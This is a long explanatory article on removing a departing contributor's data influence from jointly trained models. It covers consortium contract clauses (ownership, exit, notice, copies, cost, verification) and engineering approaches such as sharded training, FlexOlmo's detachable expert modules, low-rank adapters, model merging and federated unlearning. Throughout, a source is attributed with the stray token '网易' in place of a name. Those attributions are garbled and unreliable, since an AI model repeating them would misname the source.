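Ten drug companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, had already trained a model together in MELLODDY, an EU-funded project that ran from 2019 to 2022. The model was a fairly simple neural network that predicted the biological activity of small molecules. Each company shared only the earlier part of the network and kept the last part, which made predictions for its own experiments. The project showed that competitors could train together, but people in the industry generally thought the improvement was modest.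 网易 attributes AISB's larger gain to a better starting model, more mature software and improved federated learning methods.

A company leaving MELLODDY could have taken its own final part of the model, but its influence would have remained in the shared part. AISB's participants all receive the same jointly trained model, but training it took only about a month of computing, so they could realistically retrain it without a company that left. AISB's larger gain also gives them more reason to fight over the model.

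The network has since started a second project, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins. Its four founders are AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson. AstraZeneca did not contribute to the first model. Astex and Takeda did, but they are not founders of the second project. Although there is no sign that either company wants its contribution back, an exit clause should settle whether the new group may start from a model that Astex's and Takeda's structures helped to train.

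No exit terms for the network are public. Apheris says on its page about the network that members choose which projects to join, receive the resulting models, and own the models' weights (parameters). The page doesn't cover what a company can demand when it leaves or whether it must give up its copies of the models.

### What each party brings and who owns the result

A leaver and the remaining contributors can disagree about which contributions should be removed. Besides its training data, an AISB member supplies updates, computing time and staff to agree on common formats. 网易 calls agreeing on these formats the hardest part of the project. When one company solved a formatting problem, the others could use its solution. Few leavers would want such a fix removed from everyone's software, but a clause covering "all contributions" might require it.

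The contract should cover test data separately. The 1,056 test structures came from all five companies. If one company left and withdrew its structures, the others could no longer repeat the original test, and it would be harder to tell whether removing that company's influence had damaged the model. The departing company could agree to keep its test structures available until the test has been repeated, without moving them off its own computers.

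The most detailed public agreement to compare with is EFPIA's *Model Consortium Agreement for IHI actions* (version of 11 July 2025), a template that partners adapt to their project. EFPIA is the European drug industry's trade association, and the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI) is a partnership between the EU and industry that succeeded the programme behind MELLODDY.

It defines "background" as the data, know-how and other information that a partner held before joining and that the partners have identified as needed for the project or for using its results. Data that a partner generates elsewhere and adds later come under separate headings. A consortium that trains a model could extend its list of background by recording which version of each dataset entered which training rounds. If a hospital later discovers that its 2023 scans had faulty labels, the partners can see which models used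 them.

The template separates background from "results", which come out of the project. A hospital still owns its scans after training, but that does not make it the sole owner of the trained model. Under the EU's standard grant terms, partners jointly own a result if they produced it together and cannot establish each one's share. A jointly trained model fits that description well, because each contributor's influence depends on who else took part.

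Joint ownership leaves open what each owner may do alone. Takeda might want to license the AISB model to a smaller company, or sell the business that uses it. The other members might want to retire a version that Takeda wants to keep. A contract that only makes the weights the members' joint property settles neither case, so it should also specify which decisions need everyone's consent, which need a majority, and whether a member that leaves remains an owner.

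The ownership problem is different when one company controls the models. Eli Lilly opened its TuneLab platform in September 2025 with 18 models trained on its own data, which it values at $1 billion. According to 网易, small biotechnology companies can use the models for free if they supply data. These companies need to know whether they only lose access when they stop contributing, or whether Lilly must also stop using what it has already learned from their data.

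### A leaver that must go on sharing

Under the IHI template, partners give one another "access rights" to use background and results on agreed terms. A partner that leaves voluntarily keeps the access rights it has already gained and must still give others access as the agreement and the grant require. If the funder removes a partner for breaking the rules, that partner loses its access rights at once but must still give access to everyone else.

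A company that brought a dataset into the project can leave but can't withdraw the dataset, because the others keep their rights to use it where they need it. DESCA, a widely used template for EU research consortia, similarly requires a leaver to continue granting access as if it had stayed until the end of the project.

The rule sensibly protects the partners who remain. Suppose three partners spend two years building on a hospital's collection of scans. If the hospital could take back all rights on leaving, it could ruin their work or demand money not to. Public funders also want projects to finish. But the rule was designed for contributions that a partner can hand over or license, and it is harder to apply when training takes place on the leaver's own computers. The remaining partners could argue that continued access means the hospital must keep running training rounds for them. The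 hospital could answer that it granted a right to use its data and never promised to run a computing service for a project it had left.

A consortium using one of these templates would therefore have to change the access clause to permit real withdrawal. If it only added a promise to remove a leaver's influence, the agreement would contradict itself, because one clause would let the remaining partners keep using the data while another required them to undo that use. A workable version might end access for further training on the date of departure but let the remaining partners keep the scientific findings they had already made. Patients' rights under data protection law would apply either way.

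Some researchers would rather avoid the problem. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Engkvist, whose company belongs to the open-data project Ligand-AI, suggests that companies might do better to generate new data together and put them in the public domain. OpenBind, a similar British-led project, aims to publish half a million structures of proteins bound to small molecules. Contributors know from the start that they can't expect to take anything back, and the new data need not reveal the companies' older secrets. For some consortia, a "no withdrawal" clause may well be better than a promise of removal they can't keep.

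### Notice, and what happens when a rival buys a member

EFPIA's template clause on voluntary departure sets no fixed notice period. A partner that wants to leave must first agree with the project's steering committee and the affected partners on a plan to limit the disruption. Its departure therefore depends partly on the others, who could take a long time to agree. To exclude a partner against its will, all the others must agree and ask the funder to end its participation.

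A notice period usually gives the other members time to reorganise. In joint training, a long one can defeat the purpose of leaving. AISB's first model took less than ten weeks, so a company that gave three months' notice and carried on as normal could contribute to one more complete model. To avoid this, the contract can require the leaver's data to drop out at once, or at the end of the current training cycle, while its staff and payments continue for the notice period.

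In a system like AISB's, every company has to complete each round before the next can begin. If one of the five companies stopped at once, the other four would have to halt, remove it from the system and decide whether to continue from the latest version of the model, which already includes its updates. AISB members book their computers for the same month in advance, so they might lose that month. Leaving between cycles is much easier. Apheris already lets a company join only at the start of a cycle, and a consortium could allow voluntary departures at the same point, with an immediate stop reserved for unlawful or dangerous data.

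The template also bars a partner from passing its place in the project to another company unless every other partner and the funder agree. That might not help the five banks when a competitor buys one of them, because the bank that signed the contract still exists and keeps its place under a new owner. The template extends access rights to a partner's affiliates, so the buyer might even gain rights of its own, depending on how the contract defines affiliates. The other banks would need a clause that treats a takeover by a competitor as a departure, or at least lets them suspend the acquired bank's access to new versions while they decide.

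### Which versions the withdrawal reaches

A contributor's departure can apply to future versions of the model only, to the version now in use, or to every version that anyone still holds. The first option takes by far the least work. A contract may provide for it with a phrase such as "the leaver's data will not be used in future training", which many contributors would probably take to mean that the next model will be free of their influence.

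Whether a promise to exclude the leaver's data from future training removes its influence from later versions depends on where the next training run starts. If the remaining companies continue from the current weights, they can keep the promise and still carry the leaver's influence into every later version. If they start again from the public model, the new version will be free of that influence without a special removal method, provided that they use no other material from the old model. A clause about future versions should therefore name the starting point. It might require the next major version to start from a model that was never trained on the leaver's data, and set a deadline for that version.

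This middle course would suit a consortium that retrains regularly. The leaver accepts that the current model stays in use for, say, another nine months, and the others can remove its influence during retraining they had already planned. This arrangement suits a company that leaves over strategy better than one whose patients' data should never have been in the model. If data was included unlawfully, the contract can require the members to stop using the current version, at least until they know how serious the problem is.

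### Copies and derived models

Even a perfect removal by the coordinator changes only the coordinator's copy of the model. In AISB, every participating company receives the finished model and can integrate it into its own systems. The coordinator can't take anything out of those copies. It can send a corrected version, but each company has to install it, delete the old one and find any further copies in backups or with contractors.

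An optional software clause in EFPIA's template lets partners with the relevant rights make unlimited copies of the software's executable code and distribute it as part of their own results. If a consortium treated a trained model as software under such a clause, it might soon lose track of how many copies existed.

Members also change their copies. In October 2026, Apheris introduced Foundry, a product that lets members of its networks customise the jointly trained models on their own data, inside their own infrastructure. This is much of the attraction for a drug company, which can adapt the model to the proteins it is working on. Each customised model is a new one that starts with every contributor's influence in it, and the other members may never see it.

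In the earlier example with three contributors, the shared number was 3, and without C it would have been 1.125. Suppose A copies the 3 and fine-tunes it by moving halfway to its own target of 0, which gives 1.5. Starting from 1.125, the same step would have given 0.5625. The difference is 0.9375, exactly half of C's influence on the shared model. If C now withdraws and the coordinator replaces the 3 with 1.125, A's private model is still 1.5. Each further step A took would halve C's remaining influence, but it would never reach zero. Real fine-tuning is less regular, but replacing the shared model still doesn't change models already derived from it.

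The contract can require each member to keep a register of the versions of the shared model it holds and the models it has built from them. When someone withdraws, the members would have a fixed time to install the corrected version and repeat their own fine-tuning on it. They need their fine-tuning data for this, so the register should record where that data is stored. It should also cover models trained on the shared model's predictions.

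The terms need to limit what is removed when a member leaves. If Bristol Myers Squibb used the AISB model to find a promising compound and then tested it in the laboratory for two years, no sensible agreement would make it give up the compound because Takeda had left. Members will probably want to keep such findings whatever happens. If the contract doesn't cover this, they could end up disputing who owns a medicine.

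A company that leaves also has a copy of the model. If it can have its influence removed from everyone else's copy but keep the old version for itself, it benefits from their data while denying them its own. The obvious fair rule is that it can either leave its contribution in and keep the last version it helped train, or withdraw its contribution and delete that version and everything it derived from it. The remaining companies then have as much difficulty checking the leaver's deletion as it has checking theirs.

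A consortium could keep the model on one server and let members send it questions instead of giving them copies. It could then replace the model for everyone at once. But an AISB member's question could reveal something valuable, such as the structure of an unannounced drug candidate, which is partly why the companies run the model on their own machines. Local copies make those secrets easier to protect but can make a withdrawal harder to enforce. Central hosting could suit the five banks better, since they might be willing to send each payment to a shared service for a fraud score.

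### A rule that treats trained models as derived data

A research funder can settle some of these questions for everyone who uses its data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did this in 2025 for generative AI models trained on controlled-access human genomic data, which researchers may use only for an approved project. In broad terms, the NIH treats such a model like other data derived from the original records, so researchers may not share it freely or keep it after the project closes.

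Such a rule is attractive because nobody has to prove that a model has memorized anyone's genome; knowing what the researchers trained it on is enough. But the rule applies when the project ends, so it does not give each person in the dataset a right to have their own influence removed. It also requires disposing of the whole model.

A consortium could copy the idea with one sentence saying that any model trained on a member's data counts as data derived from that member. Combined with an ordinary duty to return or delete data, this would let any member destroy the shared model by leaving. The other members would probably not accept losing the model after spending months training it. They might accept the clause if they could also satisfy the duty by retraining without the departing member's data, and keep using the old model in the meantime.

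### Who pays, and what proof the others owe

The computing for a complete retraining may cost less than people expect. If the four remaining AISB companies repeated the month of training with 16 GPUs each, they would use about 46,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, this would cost roughly $140,000, which is little for companies of this size. It would be harder to find a month in which all four could run their secured systems together, and the engineers to supervise them. A payment clause that covers only the computing bill would therefore miss much of the expense. For a large language model trained from scratch, however, the computing bill alone could be prohibitive.

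It seems fairest to divide the cost of removal according to why a company leaves. A company that supplied data it had no right to share should pay, because it caused the problem and could best have prevented it. A company that leaves because the others broke the agreement should pay nothing. Where nobody is at fault, the members could share the cost, or each could pay into a reserve at the start. EFPIA's template offers a modest precedent for capping what a departing member owes. A publicly funded partner that leaves must compensate the others if its late reports cause them to lose grant money, but never for more than the value of its own contribution to the project. With a similar cap, members of a training consortium would know the most that leaving could cost them.

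The template requires a partner to return or destroy unused materials, as the supplier chooses, and to confirm any destruction in writing. The clause seems to be written for physical samples, since it also forbids feeding them to people or animals. Written confirmation works reasonably well for a box of tissue samples that the supplier can count, but for a trained model it gives the contributor a statement that outsiders can't check, much like the one Clarifai gave the people in the OkCupid photographs.

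A stronger clause would name a test for successful removal, but the test needs to be chosen carefully. The AISB team attacked its finished model, trying to reconstruct training data and to find out whether particular structures had been in the training set. It found no exploitable leak, 网易 reports. The researchers add that to confirm a compound's presence, an attacker would already need its complete experimental structure. This is reassuring about secrecy. But if the contract defined successful removal as a model in which such attacks can't detect the leaver's data, the AISB model would apparently pass with every company's influence still in it, and the coordinator could meet its obligation without removing anything.

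A useful clause would instead require a comparison of the corrected model with a retrained reference, or at least with the original model, on data that the leaver has kept. It would specify who runs the comparison, what difference counts as a failure and what happens then. It would also require the coordinator to keep the necessary records. Apheris puts one company's update at roughly 2 gigabytes, so 500 rounds with five companies would produce about 5 terabytes, which is cheap to store. The members may worry more that the archived updates could reveal something about their data, and might have an independent party hold the archive in encrypted form until an agreed date.

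### A checklist for the contract

A lawyer and an engineer should review these clauses together before the first training round, because several of them require work that only an engineer can confirm is possible.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| List of contributions, with dataset versions and training rounds | Nobody can establish which models used the leaver's data |
| Powers of each owner over the weights | One owner licenses or keeps a version that the others want to retire |
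| End of access for further training on departure | The leaver has to go on supplying data to a project it has left |
| Early stop for the data, longer notice for everything else | The leaver's data go into another model during the notice period |
| Takeover by a competitor | A rival gains access by buying a member |
| Versions covered, and the starting point of the next one | The "new" model inherits the leaver's influence |
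| Register of copies and derived models, with a deadline for replacing them | Old versions stay in use after the coordinator has corrected its own |
| Findings that members may keep | A withdrawal turns into a dispute over a product |
| The leaver's own copy | The leaver withdraws its contribution but keeps everyone else's |
| Cost by reason for leaving, with a ceiling | The members agree on removal but nobody will pay for it |
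| Named test, tester and records | The leaver receives a certificate that it cannot check |

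## Building a model from which a contribution can be taken out

A contract can promise to remove a leaver's influence only if the engineers have a way to do it. The most reliable way is to keep the contributions apart from the start. In the earlier example, A, B and C trained one number together, and subtracting C's updates gave the wrong answer because A's and B's later updates depended on them. Suppose each had instead trained its own number for the same two rounds. A would have ended at 0, B at 2.25 and C at 6.75. Their average is 3, as in joint training. If C leaves, the others drop its number and average 0 and 2.25. The result is 1.125, which matches the retrained reference exactly.

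Separate and joint training give the same result here only because the model is simple. In a neural network, contributors who train separately usually learn less from one another, and someone has to store and run all the separate parts.

### Sharded training

A developer that holds everyone's data can train several models instead of one. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, called their version SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer divides the data into parts called shards and independently trains a complete model on each. To make a prediction, it runs all the models and takes a majority vote or averages their answers.

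If ten hospitals contribute equal amounts of data and each has its own shard, a departure requires retraining at most a tenth of the system. If one patient withdraws, the developer retrains only her hospital's model, using the hospital's other records. If a whole hospital leaves, the developer can delete its model and count the votes of the other nine.

This works only if records are assigned to shards by contributor. Bourtoule and colleagues had individual users in mind and normally assigned records to shards at random. With a random split, every shard would contain some of the departing hospital's records, and the developer would have to retrain all ten models.

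Slicing saves some more time. The developer adds each shard's data to training in stages and saves a copy of the parameters before each stage. If a withdrawn record was added at stage eight of ten, retraining can resume from the copy saved before stage eight. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, because removing a record added at an early stage still requires almost a full run.

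Sharding reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, their method handled eight removal requests 4.6 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories, it was only 1.4 times faster for 39 requests. The share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points because each shard had too few examples of each category.

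Accuracy fell much less when every shard's model started from a model already trained on other images. With ten shards of CIFAR-100, accuracy was then about four points below that of a single model. A shared starting model provides the general knowledge that a small shard cannot, and most later designs rely on one.

Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training a controller to choose which shard's model to rely on for each input. They decided against it because it improved accuracy only modestly and the developer would have to retrain the controller whenever someone whose data it was trained on left. FlexOlmo, the language model with detachable modules, has a similar difficulty.

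### How FlexOlmo keeps its contributors apart

FlexOlmo applies separate training inside a single language model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feedforward network, which transforms each token by itself and contains most of the parameters. Each of FlexOlmo's 32 layers has one shared attention part but several feedforward networks, called experts, and a small component called a router determines which of them process each token. This design is known as a mixture of experts. In most such models the experts are trained together, but FlexOlmo's are trained separately and then combined.

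Shi and colleagues built it in three steps.

1. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text and froze it.
2. Each data owner copies the public model's feedforward networks and places the copies beside the frozen originals. It trains only these copies, and a row of numbers for the router, on 50 billion tokens from its own data. The copies are the owner's expert module.
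3. The owners send in their modules and rows, and the coordinator puts them all next to the public model.

The frozen public model gives the modules a common reference point. When the modules were not trained this way, they drifted too far apart to work well together, and the combined model scored 38.8 instead of 46.7 in a smaller test with three owners.

The router calculates a score for every module from a list $x$ of $h$ numbers that represents the current token:

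$$r(x) = W_r x, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x)_i)\, M_i(x)$$

The table $W_r$ has one row $r_i$ for each owner and one for the public model. The score of module $i$ is the product $r_i \cdot x$, which is high when the token resembles the text that row represents. The $k$ modules with the highest scores process the token and produce outputs $M_i(x)$. Softmax turns these modules' scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $y$ is the weighted sum of the outputs. The full model has eight modules, including the public one, and uses four for each token.

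An owner can produce its row without contacting the others. It takes a sample of its documents, uses an existing model to convert each into a list of $h$ numbers, and averages the lists. The row then trains along with the module.

Each row has competed only with the public model's row, so nothing in training teaches the router to choose between, say, news and poetry. The news row might score well on anything that differs from ordinary web text, poems included. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number $b_i$, the bias, to each owner's score and use the module only if

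$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

If the news module scores 2.3, the public model 2.0 and the bias is −0.5, the news module's score drops to 1.8 and the token goes to the public model. The bias restricts each module to text that closely resembles its owner's data. Adding the bias raised the average score in the smaller test from 45.8 to 46.7.

### Taking a module out

Suppose a token gets a score of 1 for the public model, 2 for news and 0 for maths, and all three process it. Their weights are 24%, 67% and 9%. When the newspaper withdraws, the coordinator deletes its feedforward networks and its router row in every layer, which requires no training. The same token then gets 73% of its output from the public model and 27% from maths.

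The weights change, but the parameters of the remaining modules do not. Their owners trained them without any contact with the news module, so the parameters are the same as if the newspaper had never joined. The removal is therefore exact, at least as long as the coordinator does no further training after assembling the model.

Cutting out a module is less reliable when the model was trained as a whole. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, so that a developer can keep the full model for authorised users and publish a version without those experts. In the base model, removing the experts and then applying a light round of conventional unlearning removed the knowledge about as well as the strongest existing methods. That may be enough for safety, but it gives no assurance that the result matches a model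 trained without the material.

Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo with its news module removed. The model became worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed, so the remaining contributors still have a working model. The evidence that the newspaper's influence is gone comes from how the model was built, not from this test.

A newspaper that leaves to weaken a rival may have little effect. When another language model scored continuations of real news articles from 0 to 100, the combined model received 80.7 and the public model, without any news module, received 76.0.

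### What the separation costs in accuracy

Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners with datasets of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. They tested the full model on 31 tasks. They also ran a smaller test on 24 tasks with only the owners of the maths, code and educational text, which left enough computing power to train joint models for comparison.

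| Model | Seven owners, 31 tasks | Three owners, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 | 36.9 |
| Separate models, outputs averaged | 47.6 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 51.3 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 52.4 | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computing, half the data | | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computing | | 51.5 |

The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, although the overall average score rose by only about 24%, from 42.4 to 52.4. The maths score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2, and these two groups of tasks account for about half of the ten-point gain. An owner whose data cover something the public model already does well should expect a much smaller improvement.

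Averaging the outputs of separate models is the method in the table most similar to SISA. FlexOlmo scores almost five points higher on the larger test, probably because it can combine different modules at every layer instead of only at the end.

Whether separation reduces accuracy depends on what else the owners could have done. If they could have pooled all their data and used twice the computing, their model would have scored 51.5, compared with FlexOlmo's 47.8. With the same computing budget, joint training got through only half the data and scored slightly lower than FlexOlmo. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records can only compare FlexOlmo with the public model or with training alone. Training alone made the simulated owners' models narrow. The newspaper's model, for example, scored 77.7 for writing news but only 32.5 overall.

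The differences of a point or so may be due to chance. Shi and colleagues did not repeat the training to measure how much the scores vary between runs, which they say would have been too expensive.

### Whether the removal is complete

Shi and colleagues state that deleting a module guarantees complete removal of its data, meaning that nothing the owner contributed should remain elsewhere in the model. Optional tuning of the router breaks this guarantee.

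After assembling the modules, the coordinator can tune all the router rows together, using only public text. A newspaper that later withdraws can still leave a trace in two ways. First, the rows adjust to one another, so the remaining maths row has values that suited a model with a news module. Second, the newspaper's private articles help determine which public text the coordinator uses. Each owner supplies public documents that resemble its own, which it finds with a classifier trained on 250,000 of its private documents and as many public ones. Everyone's rows are then tuned partly on the newspaper's selection.

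The trace cannot be large, because eight rows of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers make up only about a million of the model's 37 billion parameters. These numbers are very unlikely to reproduce an article, but they may send some tokens to different modules than if the newspaper had never joined, so the removal is no longer exact.

The coordinator can make the removal exact again if it has kept the untuned rows. It starts from those rows, leaves out the newspaper's module and its selection of documents, and repeats the tuning. This takes 5 billion tokens of public text, a tenth of what each owner used to train its module, and doesn't require the newspaper's help. The coordinator could also skip the tuning, which lowers the average score by 1.1 points in both tests, although the untuned model did better at maths (52.1 against 48.5). A consortium that expects departures might reasonably accept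 the slightly lower average.

Any other training after assembly creates the same problem on a larger scale. Developers normally train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Doing this to all the modules at once would blend the contributions again. Ai2, the research institute behind FlexOlmo, describes a follow-up called BAR in *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). BAR trains each such ability separately on a shared base.

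The public model can contain the leaver's material too. Shi and colleagues took their news articles and their public text from the same web collection and separated them with a classifier. The public model may already have learned from a real newspaper's articles, or from copies of them on other sites. Deleting the news module doesn't remove what the public model learned from them, or what another newspaper's module learned from a news agency report that both newspapers printed.

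People may be able to extract some of a module's training data while the module is in use. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the maths data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, no maths data | 0.1% |
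| Maths expert alone | 1.6% |
| Combined model with the maths module | 0.7% |

The public model's 0.1% seems to come from openings that allow only one obvious continuation. Shi and colleagues expect the other datasets to leak less, because the maths data were the smallest set and the module was trained on them three times. Anyone with the combined model's parameters can isolate the maths module and attack it directly, so its owner should plan for a leakage rate closer to 1.6% than 0.7%. For sensitive records, Shi and colleagues recommend training the module with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect it.

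Deleting a module also doesn't remove it from the copies of FlexOlmo's weights that other people have downloaded since Ai2 published them. An operator that only switches a module off still has the file. That is useful when a licence allows research but forbids commercial use. A withdrawal, however, requires the operator to erase the file.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, argue that detachable modules are awkward to distribute and make a model harder to run. They propose a single set of weights in which a secret key rearranges about 5% of the parameters. With the key, their small test model recalled all 400 invented biographies it had been trained on, and without the key it recalled none. The key could replace modules as a way to control who may use a contribution, but it would not help a contributor that wants to leave, because its data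 would still have shaped the published weights.

### Smaller modules for Danish hospitals and universities

Every FlexOlmo module adds 4.3 billion parameters, so a model with dozens of owners would not fit on the computers most of them have. Danish Foundation Models, a project developing open language models for Danish, ran into this limit. Ai2 describes its potential partners as hospitals, universities, public bodies and smaller companies, many of which hold text they cannot share. The Danish project wants to let users download only the languages and subjects they need.

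Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, replaced most of the modules with low-rank adapters. An adapter stores only a compressed version of the difference between an owner's module and the public model:

$$W_i \approx W_0 + B_i A_i$$

Here $W_0$ is a table of the public model's parameters, $W_i$ is the owner's version, and $B_i$ and $A_i$ are two thin tables whose product approximates the difference. Their width is called the rank. A full 4,096 by 4,096 table has 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of rank 64 have about half a million in total.

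The Danish team subtracted the public model from six finished FlexOlmo modules and compressed what was left, rather than training new adapters. An owner following this procedure would save memory but would still have to train a full-size module first. The best combined model had 10.75 billion parameters instead of 33.27 billion and scored 47.18 on average, against 45.46 for the full-size modules. When the team tested each module separately with the public model, only the maths module became worse, by 1.3%. Reasoning tasks generally needed higher ranks than knowledge tasks.

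The choice of tests may help explain the surprising result that a compressed model did better than the original. The average covers six groups of general tasks and leaves out the specialised tests of news, poetry, code and maths, on which FlexOlmo's modules had been most useful. In the best model, the news adapter had a rank of 1 and was 0.04% of the full module's size. Very little of the newspaper's contribution can have survived, and the general tasks would hardly have shown the loss.

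The baseline also seems weak. On the same six groups, the scores Shi and colleagues report average 47.5 for the public model alone and 52.2 for FlexOlmo with its router tuned. The Danish team lacked the educational module, which is not public, and did not tune the router, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they leave some doubt about how much the six small adapters added to the public model.

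Adapters are as easy to detach as full modules if each one builds directly on the public model. FlexMoRE's design also allows an adapter to build on another owner's adapter, although the team did not test this. If a hospital based its adapter on a university's and the university left, the hospital's adapter would stop working properly, and the only clean solution would be to retrain it from the public model. A consortium that wants easy withdrawals should forbid members from building on each other's adapters.

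### Subtracting a contribution from a merged model

Keeping modules separate takes up memory. With adapters or ordinary fine-tuning, a developer can instead merge the contributions into one set of parameters and still remove them later. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) start every contributor from the same model $M_0$. Each contributor trains alone, once, to produce a model $M_c$. The developer calculates the differences $\tau_c = M_c - M_0$, combines them and adds the result to $M_0$. To remove contributor $u$, the developer subtracts $\tau_u$.

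The same subtraction failed when A, B and C exchanged updates after each round. It works here because the contributors didn't exchange updates, so the leaver had no effect on the others' differences.

Kuo and colleagues discard the individual differences to save space and recalculate the leaver's difference when they need it. This requires the leaver's data again, and the training has to produce exactly the same numbers as before, on the same hardware and software. A hospital that has just asked for its records to be deleted is unlikely to want to provide them for another training run. The storage saved may justify this method when there are hundreds of contributors, but a group of five banks could keep all five differences.

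Merging many models usually damages them. Kuo and colleagues tried it with 100 medical papers, treating each as a contributor, and plain merging scored 37.4. They reached 80.7 by giving each contributor a mask, a list of the parameters to use from the merged model. Before training, they chose a random direction, up or down, for every parameter, and each contributor could move a parameter only in that direction. The mask recorded which parameters the contributor moved.

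Earlier methods calculated the masks from the merged model, so every mask depended on every contributor, and removing one of 500 meant retraining the other 499. Each of Kuo and colleagues' masks depends only on its contributor's own training and the random directions, so the developer can delete one without changing the others. Removing all 500 contributors one after another took about 250 times less retraining than it would with a single model trained on pooled data.

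The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A mask mainly restores what a contributor's own model could already do. Someone without a mask gets the merged model, which can perform poorly, so the method is better suited to storing hundreds of personal versions than to combining their knowledge.

*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) goes further in that direction. It keeps everything learned from a user in a separate folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes, which contains a small adapter and some settings. The shared parts of the model hold nothing specific to that user. Withdrawal only requires deleting the folder, because the user's data never improved the model for anyone else. But banks or drug companies train together to get that improvement.

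### When separation is worth its cost

Separation is most attractive when the contributors cover different subjects. A router can distinguish maths from news, but it would have little basis for choosing between five banks' modules all trained on similar payments. Similarly, Kuo and colleagues' method worked well when contributors' data differed or conflicted. On programming questions from Stack Overflow, where the contributors' data were much alike, it could not match pooled training.

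The banks might do better with five sharded models combined by a vote. Of the datasets in these experiments, the shopping records are the most like fraud data, and SISA lost less than two points of accuracy on them. The weakness would probably be rare kinds of fraud, because one bank may have only a handful of examples, and accuracy fell on ImageNet when shards had too few examples of each class. The banks could test this with little effort before deciding.

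Dividing a model by contributor can also limit its performance. *EMO* (2026), another follow-up to FlexOlmo, argues that training separate experts on predefined subjects has this effect, and it instead lets groups of experts form during training. That may produce a better model, but its modules no longer correspond to particular contributors, so if a newspaper left, there would be no single module to delete.

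The computing needed to run the model may matter more than a few points of accuracy. FlexOlmo uses 20 billion parameters for each token, compared with the public model's 7 billion. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, and running a model takes two. Retraining an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on the 400 billion tokens used to train FlexOlmo's experts would therefore take about as much computing as running FlexOlmo's extra 13 billion parameters for 650 billion tokens. A busy public chatbot might process that many tokens in weeks. If its developer held all the data and expected one departure in several years, retraining would take less computing. A hospital's internal assistant might never process that many, and the hospital's partners may not be allowed to pool their data for retraining anyway.

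The drug companies in the AISB Network are closer to the chatbot developer in this respect. They can feasibly repeat their joint training, and their structures are all used for the same task, so they have little reason to split the model into a separate module for each company.

A consortium can treat some contributors differently from others. Bourtoule and colleagues found that a developer who knows which people are likely to withdraw can group their data and reduce retraining further, with little or no loss of accuracy on simple tasks. A language model's developer could likewise train a separate module for each newspaper with a three-year licence and train on irrevocably licensed archives together. This would be harder for the five banks, since none of them knew which one a competitor would buy.

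## Removing a contributor from a model that is already blended

Most jointly trained models have no part that belongs to a single contributor. When a contributor leaves, the others must either retrain the model without that contributor or correct the existing parameters. They should first work out the cost of retraining, because it gives an exact result, while the cheaper corrections only approximate it. To measure how close a correction came, a consortium has to retrain anyway, at least in a small pilot.

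### Training again, from the start or from a checkpoint

Full retraining repeats federated averaging from the original starting parameters with only the remaining contributors. It requires no records of earlier updates and no help from the departing contributor. However, the remaining contributors must all make their data and computers available again, probably for about as long as the first training took.

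A consortium can often save part of this time with checkpoints, which are copies of the shared model saved during training. Suppose training lasted 100 rounds and a hospital joined after round 80. The checkpoint from the end of round 80 contains nothing from the hospital, so the others can load it and repeat only the last 20 rounds. The removal is still exact, because a full retraining without the hospital would begin with the same kind of 80 rounds. If the hospital took part from the start, the only checkpoint without its influence is the starting model, and removing the hospital means repeating all 100 rounds.

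Retraining can restart from the last checkpoint saved before the leaver first trained, and the leaver may have first trained some time after it signed up. In a federation of 500 phones where 4% train in each round, a phone first trains around round 25 on average. Restarting from a checkpoint saved just before that round would save about a quarter of a 100-round retraining.

Checkpoints take up little space. In the AISB Network, saving the shared model every ten rounds during a 500-round training run would take about 100 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the space needed to store all the companies' updates. Checkpoints also reveal less about any one company, since every participant already received those models during training. After a withdrawal, the coordinator should delete the checkpoints from the rounds in which the departing company took part, because they still contain its influence.

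The coordinator doesn't have to go back as far if the leaver accepts some remaining influence. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes SIFU, a method that looks for the most recent shared model on which the leaver's past contributions had only a limited effect. The method then needs a proven bound on the influence that remains.

DeFedOblivio, a framework for companies whose business partnership ends, also works by going back to an earlier state. The Fraunhofer Institute for Software and Systems Engineering (ISST) in Dortmund developed it with Fujitsu Research and planned to demonstrate it at the Hannover Messe trade fair in April 2026. Fraunhofer's *Removing corporate data from AI models* explains that the system returns to the point in training where the departing partner introduced its data, then resumes training without that partner. According to Fraunhofer ISST's *DeFedOblivio*,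 a committee runs the process. All participants have the same rights and duties and validate decisions together, so the system should keep working if one of them makes mistakes or cheats. This could suit competitors who would not trust any single participant to carry out a withdrawal.

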